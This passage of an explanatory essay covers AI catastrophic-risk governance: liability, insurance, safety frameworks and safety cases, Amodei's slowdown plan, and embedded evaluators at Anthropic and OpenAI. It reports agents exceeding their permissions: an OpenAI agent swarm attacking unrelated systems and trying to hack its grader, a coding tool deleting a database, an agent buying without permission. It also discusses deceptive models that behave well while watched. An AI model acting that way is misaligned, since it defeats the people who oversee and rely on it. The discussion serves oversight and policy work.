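The experts also rated how vulnerable each party was, and the order nearly reversed. Users and affected people scored 4 to 5, general-purpose developers 3 to 4, and infrastructure providers only 2 for most risks. Saeri and colleagues point out that air passengers are in the same position, since they rely mostly on engineers and regulators for their safety. But aviation has compulsory standards, enforcement and liability to make the responsible parties take care, and AI so far has little of this. The researchers also say that sharing responsibility more widely could provide defence in depth, where several safeguards would all have to fail before harm occurred, or could create an "accountability sink", where no one takes responsibility because everyone shares it.

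The results are of limited use for assigning duties because the experts gave one mark for obligation, capability and causal influence together. A low mark for a cloud company could mean that it can do little about a risk, or that it could do a great deal but the experts do not consider it the company's job. A government deciding whether to regulate data centres needs to know which. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that their category put sellers of computing power together with suppliers of data. They regard much of the disagreement about responsibility as a dispute over values, which more data would not settle.

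#### Their estimates of catastrophe

The same experts estimated how severe the harm from each risk would be between late 2025 and late 2030 under two scenarios: "business as usual", with no additional measures against AI risks, and "pragmatic mitigations", with sensible and cost-effective efforts by companies and governments. Under business as usual, they gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome. With mitigations, all 24 stayed above 5 per cent, and five stayed above 10 per cent: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power.

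| Risk | Business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18% | 11% |
| Misalignment | About 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

These very high numbers refer to catastrophic outcomes, which need not involve extinction. Saeri and colleagues called an outcome catastrophic if it involved, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible harm on a civilisational scale, such as the worldwide collapse of democracy. The law professor Gabriel Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States alone $16 trillion, which is 160 times the financial threshold. A disaster could therefore easily pass the threshold without affecting humanity's long-term prospects.

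The percentages also cannot be added up, because the categories overlap and one event could count under several of them. An AI-designed pathogen, for example, belongs under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. Treating 18 risks of 10 per cent each as independent would make at least one catastrophe 85 per cent likely, but it would ignore this overlap. The researchers did not ask for a combined probability. They also warn that people who volunteer for such a survey may worry more than other experts, and that experts tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do. With mitigations, the risks in the table fall by about 7 to 10 percentage points, which shows that the experts expect precautions to help. This drop is weak evidence about any actual precaution, because each expert could imagine a different set.

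### Who should pay

Economists have given courts a rule for assigning responsibility. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed that the cost of an accident should fall on the *cheapest cost avoider*, the party that could have prevented it at the lowest cost. That party will then take the precaution whenever it costs less than the accidents it prevents, and nobody will waste money on a more expensive precaution.

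Suppose each of the 300 grid operators could have had an engineer check the agent's work for $1 million a year, or $300 million in total. The software firm could have restored human approval for $10 million, and the developer could have trained the fault out of the model for $50 million. If the blackout is the only accident to consider, the software firm should pay. But if 20 other firms have built products on the same model and each needs its own $10 million repair, the 21 repairs would cost $210 million, and the developer becomes the cheapest avoider.

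Legal writers disagree along the same lines. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, doubts that providers of AI tools are the cheapest avoiders when users break securities law. Segal (2026), in *The Cheapest Cost Avoider is Dead*, worries about the opposite mistake of blaming the doctor, driver or loan officer closest to an injury, who often looks like the cheapest avoider but has no control over the system behind it. Segal would place liability on whoever can best observe and govern the risk as a whole. Both may be right about their own cases, because the user's intentions are the main factor in fraud but not in a model's faults.

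What victims have to prove matters as much as whom they sue. Under ordinary American negligence law, they must show that a company failed to take reasonable care. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil expects this to be very hard with AI, because victims must identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury, and not building the system does not count. He favours strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. American courts already apply strict liability to unusually dangerous activities, and in *Your AI Breaks It?* Weil gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on extreme risks from technology, has drafted a model bill that would apply strict liability to frontier developers and void any contract that shifted the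 cost to someone else.

Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, defends negligence by arguing that developers do not receive all the benefits of their models. The same model might help a hundred companies to repair their software and one criminal to attack it. A developer that has to pay for the attack but receives little of the repairs' value will block the ability altogether. Weil has suggested subsidies for activities that benefit outsiders, but Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not weaken a developer's reason to block that particular ability. Ramakrishnan would instead make negligence easier to prove. If a model behaved in a way that would be a crime for a human, victims could take their case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness.

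### Harms too large for any court

Liability of either kind deters a company only up to the value of what the company can lose. Suppose the developer in the example is worth 500 billion dollars, and that before it released its model there was a 0.1 per cent chance of the blackout. The expected loss to society was

0.001 × 10 trillion dollars = 10 billion dollars

The company could not lose more than it was worth, so its own expected loss was

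0.001 × 500 billion dollars = 0.5 billion dollars

A safety programme that removed the whole risk for 2 billion dollars would have been an excellent bargain for society, but the company would have spent 2 billion to save itself half a billion. Its shareholders could have objected to the programme even if everyone had known the exact probability and the courts had worked perfectly.

After extinction there would be no court and no claimant, so the company would pay nothing. Its owners and managers would die too, which gives them a personal reason to be careful, but a manager who values only his own life and his family's considers only a handful of the eight billion lives at risk. Permanent loss of control would also leave victims without a remedy if courts could not enforce their judgments against the AI systems in charge. If humanity loses its influence gradually, courts may keep working for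 years but have no case to decide, because no single act by one company causes an injury that someone could sue over. Weil (2024) concedes in *The limits of liability* that lawsuits cannot realistically deal with such diffuse harms. Governments can also shield themselves from liability, and developers can move to countries with weaker rules.

### Charging for near misses

Weil's main remedy is to make companies pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. If an AI system caused a smaller harm that revealed a risk of a much larger one, the court would award punitive damages on top of the victims' compensation to reflect the larger risk.

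Suppose there was also a 10 per cent chance that the agent would disable a safety system at only one operator and black out a single town. Of the expected loss of 10 billion dollars from the great blackout, 9.5 billion lies beyond the reach of ordinary damages. For the developer to take all of it into account, the court would have to add

9.5 billion dollars ÷ 0.1 = 95 billion dollars

to the town's compensation. A company worth 500 billion could pay that, and the prospect would make the 2-billion-dollar safety programme worthwhile. If the chance of the smaller accident were only 1 per cent, the award would have to be 950 billion dollars, more than the company has. In this example the remedy works in full only if the warning is at least 19 times as likely as the catastrophe.

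Punitive damages cannot be large enough to match the risk of extinction. American regulators value a life at roughly 10 million dollars. At that value, the deaths of eight billion people would be a loss of 80,000 trillion dollars, and a 0.1 per cent chance of that is an expected loss of 80 trillion. A company worth half a trillion could not pay that much, even if a near miss were certain to come first. The threat of bankruptcy after a near miss could still strongly deter a careless developer, but it could not make the developer treat the risk of extinction as seriously as it deserves.

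Weil accepts that the remedy would do little about dangers that give no warning, such as a system that behaves well until it can no longer be stopped. One reader objected that companies might learn to prevent small accidents without making the large one less likely. Weil agrees that this could happen, and would base the damages on how far precautions against the small harm also reduce the large risk.

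A court would also need to know the probability of a catastrophe, and estimates differ so widely that each side could find an expert to support a very different award. The remedy would probably need new legislation, because American courts award punitive damages for malice or recklessness, and Weil knows of no precedent for basing them on harm that did not occur.

### Insurers instead of auditors

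American legislators have been considering schemes in which private organisations certify that a developer is safe. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would require the largest developers to hire licensed auditors, and Connecticut has enacted a pilot scheme. Weil (2026), in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, objects that the developer would normally choose and pay its auditor. Before the financial crisis of 2008, issuers of securities chose and paid their credit-rating agencies in the same way, and could shop around for a lenient one.

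He would require developers to carry liability insurance instead. Insurers would have a reason to judge the danger accurately, because they would have to pay claims if they underestimated it and would lose customers if they overestimated it. They could make cover conditional on repairs, charge more for models that are hard to evaluate, and reassess a developer before a large new training run. The government would only have to set the minimum cover and make sure that insurers could pay. Weil points to car insurers in the United States, which fund an institute that rates the safety of cars. But the scheme depends on liability, because a company that nobody can sue has little to insure against. Weil and Arnold (2025) warn that insurance would probably not work without it.

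In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers would make AI much safer, based on how insurers tried to reduce the risk of cyberattacks. Companies kept most attacks secret, so insurers had little data. Insurers assessed customers with questionnaires that missed important technical details, and set most premiums by a company's revenue or industry, which gave customers little reason to spend more on security. A surge of ransomware in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, and many customers' premiums doubled or tripled. The lawyers that insurers provided sometimes kept details of attacks out of the record in case of a lawsuit, which made it harder to learn from them. Schwarcz and Wolff expect the same problems with AI, and would prefer laws that require companies to report risks and incidents.

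Cyber insurance has done some good. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits insurers' nervousness with making safeguards such as multi-factor authentication standard. But CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* notes that the market took about 20 years to mature and never developed good ways to verify customers' security. Weil responds to doubts about data by noting that insurers covered satellites and nuclear reactors before either had a history of losses. This answers the doubt about whether insurers can set a price, but not Schwarcz and Wolff's complaint that insurers can collect premiums for decades without making their customers any safer.

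Insurance also does little to close the gap in the blackout example. A compulsory policy of 100 billion dollars would raise the sum available to victims from 500 to 600 billion. Of the 10 billion expected loss, the developer and its insurer would bear 0.6 billion, up from 0.5 billion. Weil recognises that insurers cannot cover the largest catastrophes. He suggests that if one frontier developer causes such a disaster, all of them should owe a share of the damages, as American nuclear operators do. With five developers of the same size, this would bring the covered part of the expected loss to 2.5 billion dollars and give each developer a reason to care how safely its rivals work.

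Weil's best argument for insurance is that the same precautions often help prevent both small and large disasters. Better protection against model theft, stronger containment during tests and closer monitoring of agents would reduce ordinary insurance claims as well as the risk of losing control. In July 2026 a breach involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face exposed weakened safeguards and failed containment, which Weil would also expect in the gravest scenarios. The overlap is probably large for accidents and theft, but it is smaller for a model that hides its aims, because such a model might generate no claims until it was too late.

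### Naming someone in advance

Liability can even work against safety. Ramakrishnan points out that when developers look hard for dangers in their own models, they create evidence that victims could later use against them, so the threat of lawsuits gives them a reason to investigate and disclose less. This is a serious problem because governments and the public depend on developers to discover these dangers. Weil argues for liability in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), while Ramakrishnan calls for regulation in which government bodies or neutral experts make sure that developers investigate and reduce risks before anything goes wrong.

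Thompson reaches a similar conclusion from the problem of many hands. He would have organisations appoint particular people in advance to look for weaknesses in how they work and to correct them or recommend changes. If these overseers neglected the task, everyone would know whom to blame, even if many others had contributed to the disaster. This is useful for existential risks because an overseer's neglect can be seen while there is still time to act. For example, a government can dismiss an inspector who has not carried out inspections before a catastrophe happens.

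Thompson thinks overseers must be independent and know the organisation well, but he admits that these requirements conflict, because much of the best knowledge comes from working inside. A developer's own safety staff know its models but depend on it for their salaries. An auditor the developer selects depends on it for future business. An insurer would have its own money at risk, but might know too little to notice a dangerous model. A public agency can be independent of the developer, but it needs experts who could earn far more at the companies they inspect, and the authority to see what those companies are doing before they release a model.

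## What can the companies that build AI do?

Developers can act before anyone else, because they see a model's abilities and faults while it is still in training and can change it, restrict it or decide not to release it. Many have published safety frameworks, which set out the safeguards a model needs once it has certain dangerous capabilities. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and 11 other companies have followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, a research centre for AI governance. GovAI adds that these voluntary documents became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

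### How a safety framework works

For biological weapons, the company first describes the dangerous *capability*, which is helping people to make a pathogen. It then sets a *threshold*, such as giving substantial help to someone with only basic training in biology. The next step is a *test*, in which testers might ask two groups of novices to plan the laboratory work, one with the model and one with only an internet search. If the group with the model does much better, the framework calls for *safeguards*, such as filters that block dangerous answers and tighter security around the model's files, because a thief could run a stolen copy without the filters. Finally, senior managers make a *decision* on whether the safeguards are good enough to release the model.

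The company chooses which capabilities to test for, writes the thresholds, runs or commissions the tests, and judges the results. It can also rewrite the framework if a threshold becomes inconvenient.

OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. A model with "high" capability in one of these areas needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model with "critical" capability needs them during development too. Google DeepMind's September 2025 *Frontier Safety Framework* has similar thresholds and adds one for models that could manipulate people's beliefs and behaviour. OpenAI, by contrast, had removed persuasion from its list.

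Anthropic used to make the firmest promise of the three. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards would keep the risks below acceptable levels. On a plain reading, this meant Anthropic would stop if it could not make a model safe, whatever its competitors did. In February 2026 the company replaced this policy with a third version. The employee who led the rewrite says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people had easily got the impression that Anthropic was committed to pausing on its own, and that the company was responsible for that impression. The employee also thought some of the old requirements had distorted the company's safety work.

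The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies more on disclosure. It contains recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap of safety goals, and rules for regular "Risk Reports" in which the company assesses its own models. According to Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, has been able since April to request outside reviews of these reports and approve the reviewers.

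GovAI thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it would not follow in practice. That is fair, but Anthropic gave up its old promise because competitors were not making similar ones, and that is when the promise mattered most. Its rivals had also left themselves room to relax their commitments. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets it relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided it says so publicly. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. As long as promises depend on what competitors do, the least careful company can give the others a reason to weaken theirs. Companies revise these documents often, and Anthropic's had five versions between February and July 2026, so some details from 2025 may have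 changed.

### Safety cases and the burden of proof

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. This is a stricter standard than a framework, under which a model may pass because nobody found a problem with it. In *Affirmative safety*, Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) propose that regulators should require a safety case from every developer of high-risk AI. The regulator would name the risks and set a maximum probability for each, and the developer would have to show that each risk stayed below its maximum. Their example limits are 1 in 100,000 for a widespread loss of control and 1 in 1,000 for an unprecedented concentration of power. American reactor designers already have to show that they expect damage to the core less than once in 10,000 years.

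Requiring a safety case shifts the burden of proof to the developer, which matters when the evidence is unclear. In the blackout example, the developer's managers released the model although they knew of its fault. If they had needed a safety case, they would have had to explain the fault and show that it could not lead to a disaster. Wasil and colleagues quote the physicist Richard Feynman on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers had seen erosion in the rocket's seals on earlier flights, and Feynman warned that surviving a danger once does not guarantee surviving it again unless someone completely understands the danger.

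Three kinds of technical evidence could support a safety case: behavioural evidence from tests of the model, cognitive evidence from its internal workings, and developmental evidence from how the developer trained it. Cognitive evidence is important because a deceptive model may behave perfectly while people are watching. To check whether a developer's tools can detect such deception, Wasil and colleagues suggest that researchers train one model to follow instructions and another to follow them only when it is monitored. The developer would then have to tell the two apart in situations where their outputs are identical. A regulator could also ask about the company itself, including its security, safety culture and emergency plans.

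Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is already close to a safety case in form. Its argument about misalignment rests on eight numbered claims. One is that severe, pervasive misalignment that the company has not noticed is "very unlikely". Another is that if such misalignment exists, safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm. Suppose the first phrase means a 1 per cent chance, and the second leaves a 40 per cent chance that the safeguards fail. Together they give

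0.01 × 0.4 = 0.004

or 0.4 per cent, which is 400 times the limit of 1 in 100,000 that Wasil and colleagues suggest. The numbers are only illustrative, and Anthropic also argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. But that claim would have to reduce the risk by a further factor of 400 to meet the limit, and "unlikely" is a long way from that.

Outsiders can at least criticise a written argument. Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a Californian non-profit that tests frontier models, reviewed part of Anthropic's previous report, which dealt with AI systems that do AI research. In May, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied partly on a staff survey that METR considered too small and too imprecisely worded to provide much evidence about the risk, and it left out the possibility that AI could greatly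 speed up research before it could do all of the research itself.

The main objection to shifting the burden of proof is that no frontier developer could currently meet a limit as strict as 1 in 100,000. Wasil and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that research on models' internal workings had not yet produced findings that could meaningfully strengthen a safety case. Later work has improved on this, but a strict limit would probably still halt frontier development until developers could show they met it. Whether that would be worthwhile depends on how large the risk is. A regulator could start with a looser limit and tighten it, but it would then be openly accepting a risk that companies now take without quantifying it.

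### Amodei's plan to slow down

Frameworks and safety cases govern what a company does with a dangerous model, but neither directly limits how fast it builds the next one. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argued in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because models increasingly help build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. He warned that, if left unchecked, this process could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results.

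Amodei's other reason was the incident at Hugging Face, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. The damage was small, but he feared that within six to twelve months an equally misaligned and more capable swarm could take over a large share of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

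He had thought calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because researchers could have learned little more from the models of the time than psychologists could learn about humans by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study how these faults arise and how to remove them. He believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used the time for this work.

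The plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. These *embedded evaluators* check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished product. Amodei committed Anthropic to this step at once and cited bank supervisors as a precedent.
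2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The evaluators come first because an agreement to slow down is worth little if nobody can check whether the other companies are keeping to it.

David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, replied that the companies are already free to slow down. He is right that no law forces Anthropic to train its next model this month. But a company that slows down alone reduces only the danger from its own models, and may lose customers and staff to less careful competitors. Amodei has long answered this with the idea of a "race to the top", in which a leading company adopts good practices and others copy them to attract the same recruits and customers.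 He accepts that this works best for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field. Sacks's reply is a fair test of sincerity, but it does not solve the problem of competition.

The third step faces an objection that Amodei himself used to make. He had written that substantially slowing AI was untenable because authoritarian countries would carry on if companies in democracies held back, and he saw no way to persuade them to stop. He still considers a complete halt infeasible and undesirable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, he wants the United States to hold talks with China while continuing export controls. A larger lead over China would give American companies more time to work on safety, but a slowdown of a year or two could use up the entire lead.

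### What METR found at Anthropic

Outside testers used to examine models mainly in the run-up to release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a misaligned model could do serious harm while only the company's staff are using it, for example by interfering with the training of its successor. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model, and testers who receive only the finished model cannot check those procedures.

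The first large attempt at something better began in August 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. Anthropic let METR use its models for free but did not pay METR.

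Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks whose results a computer can grade, and METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. A composite of many benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. But that figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. Anthropic's earlier progress may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later rise look larger.

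METR attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the speed-up in October to AI, with substantial uncertainty. It was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain the speed-up. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) cites a researcher who said that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that with AI they tried far more ideas. In informal polls, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them 12 times faster at their own work. The company as a whole was only about twice as fast, because a quickly written experiment may still have to wait for a training run, and many experiments lead nowhere.

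The most worrying finding for existential risk was that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, but Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" there. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. That is possible, but METR's evidence is strongest for tasks with clear answers, and a company could do those twice as fast and still depend on people to decide which research is worth doing.

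#### Missing evidence

Readers have to take much of this on trust. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk. METR could still state its main conclusions and say where redactions mattered. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster. This is a serious concern, since publishing ways to speed up AI research would defeat the purpose of a slowdown. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial secrets, and outsiders cannot tell which redactions have which effect. Anthropic could show the full evidence to a regulator or a legislature without publishing it, and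 Mowshowitz suggests that Congress should demand it.

Even so, METR told the public that Anthropic's August report had understated the speed-up from AI. That report had described the speed-up as significant but short of double, as Brinsa recounts. METR also read a private version, in which the central estimate was just below double and Anthropic considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought that Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" had been crossed by the autumn.

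This is a weakness in the framework. If reasonable methods of measuring the speed-up give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, a threshold near 2 cannot determine whether a safeguard is required. Anthropic made the first judgement itself, and the public learned of the dispute more than three months after the models came into use.

### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded to Amodei's essay in September by promising that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to his company too. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations.

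| Assessor | What it will examine | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine the company's control over them, and whether anyone would notice | Six staff for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | Models' internal workings during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
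| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December; no published results on models that only OpenAI uses |

Many safety researchers told NPR that this fell far short of the promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. She argued that employees help outsiders find what they have missed. Apollo Research's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

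The assessors disclose the limits of their arrangements with OpenAI. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides on requests for more access, but Transluce may publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment, and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings. Apollo Research cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but Apollo can say when OpenAI declines to confirm something.

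In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) credits OpenAI for its choice of assessors and the value of their investigations, since it invited them voluntarily. But he concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's commitment. OpenAI did not mention that commitment and presented the programme as fulfilling a separate agreement with the White House.

The most serious restriction may be the one on results about internal models. Amodei's first reason for slowing down was that companies use new models to build their successors, which can happen before the public has heard of either. Transluce will have access to at least one internal model, but if it finds something alarming, it can tell OpenAI's board committee but not the public. The committee can act on the warning, but if it doesn't, the public will not know there was one.

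These arrangements partly provide the kind of overseers Thompson recommends, who know an organisation well but do not depend on it. The evaluators at Anthropic and Transluce's staff at OpenAI receive no salary from those companies. However, they depend on the companies for access, and a company that dislikes one report can decline to arrange another.

### A speed limit

At the end of November Amodei proposed legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. He also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that this delay could grow. Parekh's *AI* (2026) adds that Amodei wants the law to require a wait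 of 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

Suppose a company takes 90 days to build each model and then immediately uses it to help build the next. A 14-day wait before using each model would lengthen the cycle to 104 days and slow progress by about 13 per cent. A 60-day wait would slow it by 40 per cent, and a 90-day wait would halve it, roughly cancelling the speed-up that METR estimated. The real effects would be smaller, because researchers and older models would keep working during the wait. The 14-day wait is therefore useful mainly as extra time for tests and as a precedent for a longer limit.

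The six-week delay is a bigger sacrifice for Anthropic, and shows that a company can slow down without waiting for its rivals, as Sacks said. But it is much shorter than the year or two Amodei hopes to gain. In October, Anthropic planned to publish a fuller policy on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

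### The antitrust problem

A longer slowdown would need other companies to join, and competition law makes that difficult. A company is free to hold back its own model, but American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they sell, since customers usually end up paying more or getting less. A joint promise to delay better models could look like such an agreement, even if the motive was safety. Amodei concedes in his September essay that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

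Six days after he published it, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They claimed that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one. To win, the subscribers will have to show that the companies agreed on something, and similar public statements are weak evidence of that. METR's finding that Anthropic was still speeding up in October also makes it harder to argue that a slowdown was already in effect.

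Guidance from regulators on what the law allows could help a lot with modest cooperation, such as sharing test methods or warning one another about incidents, because these leave each company free to compete. It would help less with a shared limit on the pace of progress, which restricts competition by design. A waiting period set by law would largely avoid this problem, because companies would all follow the same rule without having to make an agreement with their rivals.

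## What can the organisations that use AI do?

Once a developer has released a model, the organisations that use it largely decide how much damage its faults can do. A bank, a hospital or an army chooses what work to give the model, which tools and data it can access, and what it may do without human approval.

The grid operators in the blackout example could not inspect the model, but they did not need to in order to keep it away from their safety systems. Similarly, a hospital cannot repeat a drug company's trials, but it still has a duty of care, meaning it must take reasonable precautions against harming its patients. It therefore controls the dose and watches for side effects.

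### Setting, tools and permissions

The *Loss of Control Playbook* by Stix and colleagues recommends limiting an AI system's deployment context, affordances and permissions. Deployers can apply these limits today, even though researchers do not yet agree on which abilities would let a system escape control, or how strong those abilities would have to be.

A system's *deployment context* is the environment it works in and its task there. An army runs little risk by using AI to transcribe archived documents, but a great deal by using it to select targets. Stix and colleagues call a context high-stakes if a malfunction would do severe harm and could set off further failures before anyone had time to respond. Their examples are critical infrastructure, the military and AI research. *Affordances* are the system's means of affecting the world, such as an internet connection or an email account.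 *Permissions* determine what it may do with them. For example, it might be allowed to read a social media site but not to post there.

Limiting an AI system's permissions is a much stronger safeguard than giving it instructions. Stix and colleagues mention an AI coding tool that deleted an entire database despite instructions not to modify the code. They also mention an OpenAI agent that bought a product when its user had only asked it to find the cheapest one, although OpenAI had trained it to ask before buying anything. Neither mistake would have been possible if the tool had lacked permission to delete the database and the agent had lacked a way to pay.

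### An agent at a grid operator

Grid operators are already bringing AI into their control rooms. Britain's system operator, NESO, is working with a unit of Alphabet, Google's parent company, to improve the instructions it sends to power stations, wind farms and batteries, according to its *Volta programme*. California's operator, California ISO, is more cautious. In the pilot described in its *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, AI makes suggestions and people make the final decision. Researchers at Argonne National Laboratory built an assistant that takes its figures from established engineering tools and verifies them before showing them to the user.

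The update agent in the blackout example had far more freedom. An operator that followed Stix and colleagues would first ask whether to use it on control systems at all. On office computers, a bad update might lose staff a day's work. If the operator still wanted the agent in the control room, it would review each of the agent's tools and permissions.

| What the agent has | Does the task need it? | A narrower arrangement |
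|---|---|---|
| Open internet access | No | Staff copy the updates to an internal server, and the agent can reach only that |
| A connection to every control system | Not all at once | The agent starts on a test copy, then moves to one substation at a time |
| Administrator rights over safety systems | No | The safety systems run on separate equipment that the agent cannot reach |
| Permission to install without approval | Only on office computers | An engineer approves each change to a control system |
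| Permission to delete old software | No | The agent archives the old version so that staff can restore it |

On the winter night, the safety system would still have blocked the urgent update, but the agent could only have reported the problem. An engineer would probably have found the error on the test copy. If not, one substation would have lost power.

Human approval is the weakest of these barriers because, unlike a separate safety system, it depends on someone's attention, and an engineer who has approved forty harmless updates will probably look less closely at the next one. If the engineers at each of the 300 operators had a 90 per cent chance of catching the faulty update, about thirty operators would still install it. If all the engineers used the same checklist from the software firm, they might all miss it.

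Stix and colleagues expect such limits to erode. A restricted system is less useful, so commercial and military pressure to loosen the restrictions will grow as models improve. More capable systems might also find ways round the restrictions. An operator should therefore review its limits whenever the software firm replaces the model with a more capable one.

### Working without the AI

A deployer can switch off a misbehaving AI system only if it can manage without that system. Apollo Research recommends emergency response plans that are easy to carry out. For the grid operator, such a plan would need engineers who can install updates by hand, written procedures, and an offline copy of the last working software. The operator could turn the agent off for a day every few months to check that the plan works and keep its engineers in practice. A second AI supplier is a poor fallback if both suppliers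 rent computers from the same cloud company.

The plan could also become impossible to carry out. If AI came to coordinate so many batteries and wind farms that no team of people could replace it, switching it off would cause a blackout. People would have lost much of their control over the system, even if the AI had no misaligned aims. An operator that wants to remain able to switch the AI off has to stop expanding its role before that point.

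### Reporting near misses

Suppose the agent gets round an access control about once every ten years at each operator, usually without harm. Each operator would think it was a freak event. But across 300 operators it would happen about 30 times a year, and anyone who collected the reports would notice the pattern within a month or two. A useful report would state which version of the model was running, what permissions it had, what it did and how staff stopped it.

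California's Senate Bill 53 requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, including loss of control, but deployers will often see the first signs of these incidents. Deployers may keep quiet for fear of embarrassment or lawsuits, as companies did about most cyberattacks. Aviation has partly solved this problem by letting pilots report their mistakes in confidence.

### Finance and its few suppliers

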